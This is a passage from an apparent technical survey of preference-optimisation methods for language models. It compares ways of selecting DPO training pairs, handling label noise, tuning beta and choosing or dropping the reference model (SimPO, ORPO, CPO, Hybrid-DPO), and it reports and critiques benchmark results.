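| Reward gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative reward gap | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit gap | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gap near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gap | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
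| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with a gap near zero gave results 3 to 10 points worse than training on random pairs, and pairs with a strongly negative gap did far more harm. Selecting by a single type of gap could also do worse than random selection. This happened with the largest implicit gap on TL;DR and, by a small margin, with the reward gap on HH-RLHF, even though the reward model ranked first in its size class on a public leaderboard. On TL;DR, even 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset by almost ten points, so some of the benefit of selection on that dataset came from training less.

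Larger models gained less. Deng and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or versions of it with the model's own responses, giving seven combinations of model and dataset. In all seven, training on the 10% of pairs selected by BeeS beat training on the full data, with gains in length-controlled win rate from 0.2 points (Qwen-2.5-14B) to 8.0 (Mistral-7B). They also report random selection for Llama-3-8B, where a random 10% did worse than the full data in all four comparisons, so the gains on this model came from choosing the pairs and not just from using fewer.

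### Removing pairs that other pairs contradict

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty by whether a model that was not trained on it can rank it correctly. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset randomly in half, trains a model with DPO on each half, and computes each model's DPO loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits, average the three losses for each pair, and train on the pairs with the lowest average loss. For UltraFeedback, they use the easiest half of the pairs.

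Gao and colleagues recorded the step after which each of 300 test pairs stayed separated, in 40 training runs with four models and different samples of the data. The pairs were separated in much the same order in every run, and the correlation between this order and the average held-out loss was above 0.92 for each model.

On AlpacaEval 2, Selective DPO raised the length-controlled win rate over ordinary DPO from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The ordinary DPO figures come from SimPO's developers, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gain. Gao and colleagues also trained models with and without the harder half of the pairs, using the same settings. Including the hard pairs lowered performance by 9.4 points on average across four models, as judged by a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled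 one, and Gao and colleagues concede that their method favours longer answers.

Training on the easy half in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard. This is more evidence against the curriculum explanation of MPO's results, since the benefit came from leaving out the harder pairs and not from the order of training.

### Keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They compute each pair's implicit reward gap using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that has been through several rounds of DPO and the SFT model it started from. They then train a different model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

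They argue that a pair's weight in the DPO gradient, $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, is larger when the gap is small. But that weight applies to the model that scored the pairs, and all pairs start with equal weight for the model they train. They also exclude negative gaps from the argument as a sign of inverted preferences, yet their algorithm ranks gaps by signed value, so it selects any pairs with strongly negative gaps first.

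The length-controlled win rates were:

| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

The advantage over random selection averages 1.1 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so none of these differences is convincing alone, though all four are in the same direction. There is stronger evidence that a tenth of the data, however chosen, did nearly as well as all of it.

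### Selecting prompts by preference variance

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks prompts instead of pairs. The model to be trained writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. For each pair of responses, the Bradley–Terry formula uses the scores to give the probability $p$ that one beats the other. The preference variance is the average of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ over these pairs. It ranges from 0, when all the responses score the same, to a ceiling of 0.25.

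This measure uses all five responses, whereas the usual gap uses only the best and the worst. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 give a variance of 0.10, and scores of 0, 0, 2.5, 5 and 5 give 0.17, although the gap is 5 in both cases.

Guo and colleagues trained two models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance. Length-controlled win rates were 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than with a random half. Across two datasets and three reward models, they were 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than with the half that had the largest reward gaps. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 34.3% when trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with their original pairs, and 32.5% when trained on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues call the labels on those pairs human, but they are GPT-4's ratings.

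They also prove that a prompt's DPO gradient can't exceed a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, calculated from implicit rewards. The theorem can't apply as stated to the first step of ordinary DPO, when all implicit rewards are zero. Every prompt then has zero variance, which would make the gradient zero, but the labelled pairs still change the policy. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments, which show a small but fairly consistent benefit.

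### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure difficulty in different ways, and with different models:

| Study | Measure | Scoring model | Pairs kept for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and Nguyen | Reward gap | Reward model trained on the dataset's human labels | Large gaps, 25% |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Gap between ratings | The language models that rated the dataset | Large gaps, about 88% |
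| Deng and colleagues | Reward gap and implicit gap | Public reward model; small model trained on part of the dataset | Large on both, 10% |
| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss on unseen pairs | Same base model, trained on the other half | Low loss, 50% |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit gap | Separate model, already trained with DPO | Small gaps, 10% |

Different definitions of difficulty don't explain the conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues. The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma$ of its implicit gap, so a high loss means a small gap, and one group discards the pairs that the other selects. Qi and colleagues included Selective DPO as a baseline, and it did no better than random selection on any dataset. But they kept only 10% of the pairs and describe the method as selecting by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which is not what Gao and colleagues do, so the comparison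 is weak evidence about the original method.

Label noise probably explains some of the harm. A model trained on half of a dataset gives a pair a negative reward gap when the pair's label contradicts what the model learned from the other labels. Gao and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main problem, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the drop in performance. But flipping helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong. If 40% are wrong, flipping the whole group makes 60% wrong. They also ran the test on a small, carefully cleaned dataset, and hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors.

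Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of different sizes on growing shares of the data, starting with the easiest pairs, and the best share rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. This supports their explanation, although the figures are the peaks of curves fitted to scattered results on a single dataset. The explanation fits badly with results from Deng and colleagues. When they trained only on the pairs with the most negative gaps, the loss fell as fast as on the pairs with the largest positive gaps, while pairs near zero were slow to learn. The model evidently learns the negative pairs easily, but training on them makes it worse. Capacity also can't explain the conflict over which pairs to keep, because the models that Gao and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback were about as large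 as the one that Qi and colleagues used.

The remaining difference is where the scoring model came from. In both studies that found low-gap pairs harmful by this measure, the model had learned from the same dataset, so a negative gap meant that a label was inconsistent with the others. Qi and colleagues' model had learned its preferences elsewhere, so a negative gap may only mean that the dataset contains preferences the model had not learned. This explanation is a guess, since neither side tried the other's scoring model. It could be tested by scoring UltraFeedback with both models and training the same policy on the tenth of pairs with the lowest gaps under each.

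Current evidence favours removing pairs when a model trained on the same data strongly contradicts their labels. The evidence for removing every pair with a small positive reward gap is much weaker.

### Rescoring public datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked labels on a larger scale in *When Data is the Algorithm*. They scored both responses in every pair of five public datasets with FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate each prompt's quality and difficulty and assign it to a task category. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the reward model's scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. The match was closer in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, where errors are easier to spot.

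A reward model can disagree with 20–30% of the labels even when fewer of them are wrong. Suppose 90% of the labels are right, the reward model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reward model then disagrees with 26% of the labels, but more than two thirds of those labels are right. Dropping every disputed pair would still lower the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 3%, but it would also remove correctly labelled pairs that make up 18% of the dataset.

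Djuhera and colleagues used the scores to build a mixture called UltraMix. They kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt that was not very easy, a label the reward model agreed with and a chosen response that scored above the lowest quarter of its dataset, with a stricter cut-off for Code-Preference-Pairs. After removing duplicates they had 170,000 pairs. This version beat TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, by only 0.2 points for a Llama model on the average of 14 benchmarks, and did worse on instruction following, competition mathematics and code. They then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, and 3,000 more on information seeking and reasoning with prompts of only average quality. The averages were:

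| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | about 271,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With mathematics and code added | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final mixture also beat TuluDPO on six other models, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. It contains pairs from four datasets besides TuluDPO, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of using more varied sources.

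Djuhera and colleagues attribute the first version's weakness to lost coverage, as reasoning and information-seeking prompts had become rarer. The benchmark scores fit that explanation, but the published task shares can't be right, because they would mean the mixture had fewer mathematics and coding pairs after 17,000 were added than before.

### Reducing a pair's weight instead of removing it

A developer can also keep doubtful pairs and let them count for less. Supervised training on the chosen response, the remedy in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, makes no use of the rejected one. Label smoothing keeps the pair but treats its label as uncertain:

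$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

where $u$ is the implicit gap. This loss reaches its minimum when $\sigma(u)=1-\varepsilon$. If ε comes from a calibrated reward gap, that happens exactly when the implicit gap equals the reward gap. A pair with a gap of 0.4 then moves the policy a little and stops, whereas the ordinary DPO loss would go on widening the margin.

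Most versions use a single error rate for the whole dataset. Gao and colleagues tried smoothing with ε = 0.4 for every pair, and the length-controlled win rate barely changed, from 15.1% to 15.2% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 17.7% for Llama-3-8B. For a dataset with 15% wrong labels, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends robust DPO, whose loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

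Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. At ε = 0.15, it is 1.21 times the ordinary loss minus 0.21 times the loss with the labels reversed. At ε = 0.4, the factors are 3 and 2, so the correction magnifies the randomness in each batch most when the labels are least reliable.

Another kind of down-weighting acts on pairs that the policy already separates well. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *ξ-DPO*, a variant of SimPO that uses no reference model. For each pair they compute

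$$m=\frac{a_c-a_r}{|a_c+a_r|}$$

where $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is $(\xi-m)^2$ while $m$ is below a target ξ, and almost flat above it. With ξ = 0.35, a pair with averages of −1.0 and −1.5 has $m=0.2$ and still counts. If the rejected average falls to −2.5, $m$ rises to 0.43 and the pair has almost no further effect. Fan and colleagues set ξ at the 95th or 99.9th percentile of $m$ before training, so hardly any pairs are switched off at the start.

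ξ-DPO beat DPO by 5.0 to 12.9 points of length-controlled win rate in four settings, and SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points. When Fan and colleagues removed the flat part of the loss in one setting, the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the starting model's 24.0%, because the squared loss then pulled well-separated pairs back together. Cutting such pairs off completely gave 57.2%, so the little weight they retain hardly matters.

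This method doesn't protect against wrong labels. $(\xi-m)^2$ is steepest where $m$ is most negative, so the pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to the label get the most weight. Ordinary DPO does the same, but less strongly, because its weight can't exceed 1.

### What filtering can cost

Any filter based on a reward model's confidence removes a larger share of pairs from subjects that were rare in the reward model's training data. Suppose 5% of pairs are in a language that was rare in that data. If only 10% of them pass the threshold, compared with 50% of the other pairs, the language's share of the filtered data falls to about 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each language or task avoids this, though the labels for the rare subjects may still be poor. Most of these studies rely on AlpacaEval 2, which has too few prompts on any rare subject to detect a resulting drop in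 quality.

Models trained on small subsets can also lose skills that need many examples. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on their selected pairs as well. Accuracy on reasoning questions was 83.5% with the full Skywork data and 61.4% with the selected 10%. A random 10% gave 63.4%, so the loss came from having less data, not from the choice of pairs.

Filtering by reward gap also carries the reward model's errors into the training data. If the model overrates long answers, the gap will be large where the longer response won and small or negative where the shorter one won, so the filter will turn a mild length bias in the data into a strong one. A second scoring model helps only if it makes different errors. Removing every pair where the label and the reward model disagree also removes the preferences of people whose tastes the reward model never learned.

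Filtering also takes computing time. Before its final training run, Selective DPO trains six models on half the data each, which is as much work as three full runs. Qi and colleagues' method took 83 minutes on Skywork, compared with 126 for DPO on all the pairs, but only because they already had a suitable scoring model. Selecting a random subset of the same size takes almost no computing time, and a developer can train on one as a control to see whether the filter improves results enough to justify the extra computation.

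## Using the starting model as the reference, and training without one

Most DPO runs use a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference. This requires no extra training, and the policy starts out identical to the reference. But it also keeps the policy close to the model that developers want to improve. A smaller β lets the policy move further away, and some later losses don't use a reference at all.

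### How tightly to hold to the SFT model

In 2023, β = 0.1 was the usual choice. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested smaller values on two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B. They trained on UltraFeedback for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability:

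| β | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Tulu | Pairs ranked correctly, Mistral | Pairs ranked correctly, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57% | 8.50% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate | 70.4% | 68.0% |

Both models did best with a β well below 0.1. The exact peaks are uncertain because each win rate has a standard error of about one point, which makes Mistral's results at 0.02 and 0.01 indistinguishable. The collapse at low β is clearer. Tulu did best at 0.02, but had lost its whole gain at 0.01 and degenerated at 0.005. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model did not collapse until 0.001. These models are old and the numbers may not carry over to newer ones, but the results show that the best β can lie close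 to the point of collapse, and that this point differs between models.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary changed from the reference to the policy. A few tokens changed far more than the rest. Among common tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, lost the most probability. It lost more as β got smaller, and the models' answers generally got longer. A fall of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. DPO's constraint doesn't prevent such a change because it applies to the sum over a whole response, and a response of several hundred tokens contains only one end-of-sequence token.

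### Beating the reference without ranking correctly

DPO trains a policy to favour the chosen response over the rejected one by a larger margin than the reference does, but after training the model generates text from its own probabilities alone. At β = 0.1, Mistral's implicit reward ranked 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly, while its probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found the same mismatch in widely used models. Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and others ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most of the datasets tested. To see why, they trained three models on HH-RLHF and tracked individual pairs. When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the progress came from widening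 margins that were already positive.

The DPO formula explains why. The policy ranks a pair correctly once its margin $m_\theta$ is above zero, which happens when the loss on that pair falls below

$$-\log\sigma(-\beta\, m_{\text{ref}})$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. If β = 0.1 and the reference margin is −7, the loss has to fall to 0.403 before the policy ranks the pair correctly. If the reference margin is −50, the loss has to fall to 0.007, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient has also dropped to 0.007, so it has almost stopped influencing the policy. At β = 0.01, the policy ranks this same pair correctly at a loss of 0.474, when the pair's weight is still 0.378. This is why the share of correctly ranked pairs rises steadily as β falls in the table above.

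How much the ranking matters is less clear. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, and chosen responses are usually longer, which alone can push ranking accuracy below 50%. When Chen and colleagues used the average log-probability per token instead, the accuracy of four preference-trained models rose from 40–42% to 53–54% on one dataset. The model will also almost never write either response in a pair. For example, a response with a log-probability of −40 has a chance of about one in 240 quadrillion. The ranking of two such responses matters only if it reflects how the model treats the texts it is likely to write.

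Early in training, higher ranking accuracy seems to go with better answers. In a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were close to their starting values. Later, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The results for Mistral and Tulu agree with this, since the smallest β gave the most accurate rankings and the worst answers of any DPO run. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor target in itself, even though the mismatch is real.

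### Ignoring the reference on pessimistic pairs

The mismatch is worst on pessimistic pairs, where the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, propose a small change to the loss, Hybrid-DPO, which replaces the reference margin with zero on these pairs and leaves it alone on the others:

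$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-\max(0,m_{\text{ref}}))\big)$$

Take their example of β = 1 and a reference margin of −3. When training has raised the policy margin from −3 to −1, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but it is 2 ahead of the reference. DPO gives the pair a weight of σ(−2) = 0.119, while Hybrid-DPO gives it σ(1) = 0.731. The weights at other points in training are:

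| Policy margin | DPO weight | Hybrid-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (start) | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.119 |

Hybrid-DPO thus gives up DPO's equal starting weights and gives pessimistic pairs more weight from the first step. The example exaggerates the effect because Yuan and colleagues trained with β at 0.01 or 0.1. At β = 0.01, the weights for a policy margin of −1 would be 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 under Hybrid-DPO. Long responses have larger margins, and a reference margin of −60 with a policy margin of −20 gives weights of 0.401 and 0.550. This moderate shift affects many pairs. On UltraFeedback, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even under a reference that had already been through preference training.

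The benchmark results, with DPO first and Hybrid-DPO second, were:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (SFT) | 22.6% → 32.8% | 18.5% → 29.6% | 7.9% → 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1% → 38.9% | 31.4% → 47.9% | 15.4% → 25.2% |
| Llama-3-8B (SFT) | 24.3% → 34.7% | 21.9% → 33.6% | 23.0% → 33.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9% → 49.5% | 41.3% → 46.2% | 31.5% → 35.2% |

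The gains range from 3.8 to 10.4 points on the length-controlled win rate and from 3.7 to 10.5 on Arena-Hard. Yuan and colleagues summarise them as an average relative improvement of 41.2%, which is the mean of the twelve relative gains in the table. This average gives more weight to gains from low baselines, so the rise from 7.9% to 13.9% counts as 76%, although it is only 6 points. The average relative gain on the length-controlled win rate alone is 30%.

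These runs also included two changes besides clipping the reference margin. The reference was a model already trained with SimPO, a loss that needs no reference, and the policy had to beat every reference margin by an extra 10. In tests with the two Llama models, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates. The clip alone, with the SFT model as the reference, beat DPO by 4.7 points, about half as much. For the Llama SFT model, the clip alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 28.8% and the share of pairs ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. That is a good improvement for a one-line change that made no real difference to training time.

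Some of the gain probably comes from longer answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct's raw win rate rose by 16.5 points but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 3.8, and the Arena-Hard results here have no length correction. The method may encourage longer answers, since a pair can be pessimistic just because its chosen response is longer. Giving pessimistic pairs more weight therefore also favours pairs with long chosen responses. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, all four Hybrid-DPO models scored 0.6 to 4.5 points below their starting models, and the Llama SFT model scored 5 points lower with Hybrid-DPO than with DPO.

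Wrong labels are another risk. If someone has marked the worse response as chosen and the reference rightly gives it a lower probability, Hybrid-DPO pushes the policy harder towards the mistake than DPO would. Yuan and colleagues assume that labels are generally reliable. A developer who doubts that should filter out the most suspect pairs first.

Yuan and colleagues abbreviate their method to HyPO, a name already used for Hybrid Preference Optimization, which Li and Khashabi compared with SimpleMix. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) included a KL penalty in the earlier method because they had proved that DPO can produce a policy with infinite KL divergence from its reference when the data cover only some of the possible responses. The earlier three-response example from Xu and colleagues showed the same problem using perfectly consistent preferences, which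 this proof doesn't require. The reference in DPO is therefore a weaker safeguard than the KL penalty in PPO, which makes it more plausible that training could work without a reference model.

### Removing the reference and nothing else

The simplest way to drop the reference is to set its margin to zero on every pair, which leaves the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)$. This is the same as DPO with a reference that gives every possible text the same probability. The KL divergence from such a reference is a constant minus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Unlike a KL penalty against the SFT model, this bonus rewards variety of any kind without keeping the policy close to sensible text.

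They trained Mistral-7B with this loss, and also with a reference that scores each response without seeing the prompt. The results at the best β for each were:

| Training | Best β | Length-controlled win rate | Average output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 7.57% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84% | 745 |
| Reference that doesn't see the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63% | 389 |

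Without a reference, the model improved on its starting point but gained less than with DPO, and its answers were twice as long. This is probably because each extra token lowers a response's log-probability. In DPO this happens under both the policy and the reference, so much of the effect of length cancels. Without a reference, nothing offsets the effect, so the policy has to raise the probability of long chosen responses a great deal to rank them above the rejected ones. The reference that doesn't see the prompt restores the cancellation, and using it brought output length back to nearly that of DPO.

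The best β is 100, which is surprisingly high compared with DPO's 0.01. Liu and colleagues suggest that a higher entropy bonus prevents degeneration. The shape of the loss may also matter. At β = 100, a pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the policy margin reaches 0.022, so the pair loses most of its influence on training almost as soon as the policy ranks it correctly.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that the reference does something useful, since it changed little else. However, it covers only one model and one dataset, and it removes the reference without replacing it, which few developers would do. The reference-free methods in use add something in its place. One of them, ORPO, had scored 14.7% in a comparable setting, more than the 13.42% of Zephyr, a well-known model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. With β tuned, DPO scored 16.25%, more than ORPO. That difference is too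 small to settle which method is better, but the change in ranking shows that an untuned β can decide such a comparison.

### SimPO, ORPO and CPO

SimPO is the best known of these losses. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the summed log-probability with the average per token and require the chosen response to win by a fixed amount:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

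Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and γ is the target margin. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and the rejected one has 40 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The rejected response has the higher total log-probability, by 30, but the chosen one has the higher average per token, −0.8 compared with −1.25, a difference of 0.45. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression in brackets is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the pair has a weight of 0.525. The pair is ranked correctly by SimPO's measure, but its margin of 0.9 is below the target of 1.

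SimPO's β multiplies the average log-probability per token, while DPO's multiplies a sum over tokens, so the two are on different scales. For a 200-token response, β = 2 in SimPO is the same as multiplying the summed log-probability by 0.01, which happens to be the β that worked best for Mistral-7B under DPO.

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) add supervised training on the chosen response instead. CPO uses the bare loss without a reference plus an SFT term. ORPO starts from the SFT loss per token and adds a weighted preference term

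$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}-\log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the exponential of the average log-probability, roughly the model's typical probability per token. With typical probabilities of 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and this term is 0.51. The SFT term keeps the chosen response probable, which a preference loss alone doesn't guarantee.

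Meng and colleagues compared these losses with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Loss | Mistral-7B (SFT) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B (SFT) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

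SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, while CPO and ORPO never beat DPO. All three methods train without a reference model, so its absence evidently doesn't explain SimPO's advantage.

SimPO was tuned over up to 48 combinations of β, γ and learning rate, compared with 12 for DPO. When Yuan and colleagues ran their own comparison, DPO scored 22.6% on the Mistral SFT model instead of 15.1%, but SimPO still led by 3.3 to 6.4 points across the four settings. They reused some of Meng and colleagues' released models, so the check was not fully independent. Yuan and colleagues' DPO score is higher than the original SimPO score for the same kind of model, which is a reason not to compare scores across papers.

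### What replaces the reference

SimPO's win rate depends more on length normalisation than on the margin, γ. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalisation, the win rate on the Mistral SFT model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero lowered the win rate to 16.8%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, removing length normalisation lowered the win rate by 13 points, while removing the margin lowered it by only 1.2. As γ rose, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate went up and then down, just as it did when β became too small in DPO.

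Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, regard SimPO's γ as a fixed stand-in for the reference margin. DPO trains the policy to exceed a reference margin that varies from pair to pair, while SimPO uses the same target margin for every pair. In support of this view, they measured reference margins while training Pythia 1B with DPO and found them in a fairly narrow range. But they plotted batch averages, which hide the differences between pairs that a fixed margin ignores.

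The data and the learning rate also limit how far the policy moves from the starting model. SimPO's recommended setup is one pass over a varied dataset at a learning rate between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. Meng and colleagues found that, under these conditions, the policy stayed reasonably close to the SFT model without any penalty. But they measured this on the chosen responses of held-out pairs, which doesn't rule out drift in the text the policy generates. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but warned that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

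None of these substitutes reliably protects skills that the preference pairs don't cover. On GSM8K, the Mistral SFT model scored 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 22.2% after SimPO. ORPO raised the score to 42.2%, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its SFT term. But that term didn't prevent a drop on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where ORPO lowered the score from 40.5% to 36.9%, a larger drop than DPO caused.

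The substitutes fail more seriously when the policy trains on its own new samples. Çağatan and Akgün used reinforcement learning to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with either a KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL penalty kept training stable, but with the entropy bonus all three models soon over-optimised the reward, their scores rising as their summaries got worse. With the bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT model even at a learning rate twenty times lower. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at 10⁻⁷, but the bonus wasn't what kept it stable, since it improved just as much with the bonus set to zero.

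When the policy moves into text that is improbable under the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. But the entropy bonus can reward further drift, because it grows when the policy assigns lower probability to its own text. The failures were large, though each setting had a single run and the models are small and old. With a fixed dataset, the policy can't discover new responses that exploit the reward, which may be why SimPO works without a reference.

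### Choosing β and deciding whether to keep the reference

With the SFT model as the reference, a sensible search starts at β = 0.1 and tries 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, going lower only if the answers are still improving. When two values do about equally well, the larger one is safer because it is further from the point of collapse. The learning rate belongs in the same search because it also determines how far the policy moves. Meng and colleagues found that it had a large effect on the results and that its best value differed between losses.

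The developer can't use validation loss to choose β, because β changes the scale of the loss. Ranking accuracy doesn't work either, since it keeps rising after the answers have begun to get worse. The developer has to compare generated answers on prompts outside the final benchmark and check their length. A sharp rise in the number of answers that reach the maximum length suggests that the end-of-sequence token has lost too much probability and that β is too small. If the reference or the loss changes, the developer has to search for β again.

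Dropping the reference saves memory, but developers can also save memory while keeping it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the saving from dropping it at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used about 10% less memory per GPU and took about 20% less time than a standard version of DPO. But they acknowledge that DPO needs no more memory than SimPO if developers compute the reference's log-probabilities separately, as Lambert recommends.

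A better reason to train without a reference is that SimPO often gives better chat answers. Doing so is reasonable when the preference pairs are fixed and diverse, the learning rate is low, the loss normalises for length, and there is time to tune γ. The fair comparison is a DPO run with a tuned β. If the policy will generate new responses during reinforcement learning, the evidence favours keeping a reference and a KL penalty. For a developer who wants to keep DPO and trusts the labels, Hybrid-DPO with the SFT model as the reference is easy to try, as long as the tests include mathematics and answer length.

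## Using a different model as the reference

Any language model that can assign probabilities to both responses in a pair can supply the offsets in DPO, so the reference doesn't have to be a copy of the SFT model. Researchers have tried larger models, models that have already been through preference training, and several models at once. A stronger reference changes how DPO weights the pairs from the first training step, but it doesn't eliminate pessimistic pairs. Nearly half of UltraFeedback's pairs stayed pessimistic even under a preference-trained reference.

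A pair's starting weight is $\sigma(\beta(m_{\text{ref}}-m_\theta))$, which is 0.5 only if the two models have the same margin. Suppose the policy starts with a margin of 7 and the new reference has a margin of 27. The starting weight is then 0.55 at β = 0.01 and practically 1 at β = 1. If the reference margin is −13 instead, the weights are 0.45 and practically 0. With a large β, DPO therefore trains almost entirely on pairs where the reference has a larger margin than the policy, and it stops training on each pair soon after the policy's margin reaches the reference's. The policy ends up copying the reference's larger margins. With a small β, the choice of reference matters much less.

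### Stronger models as references

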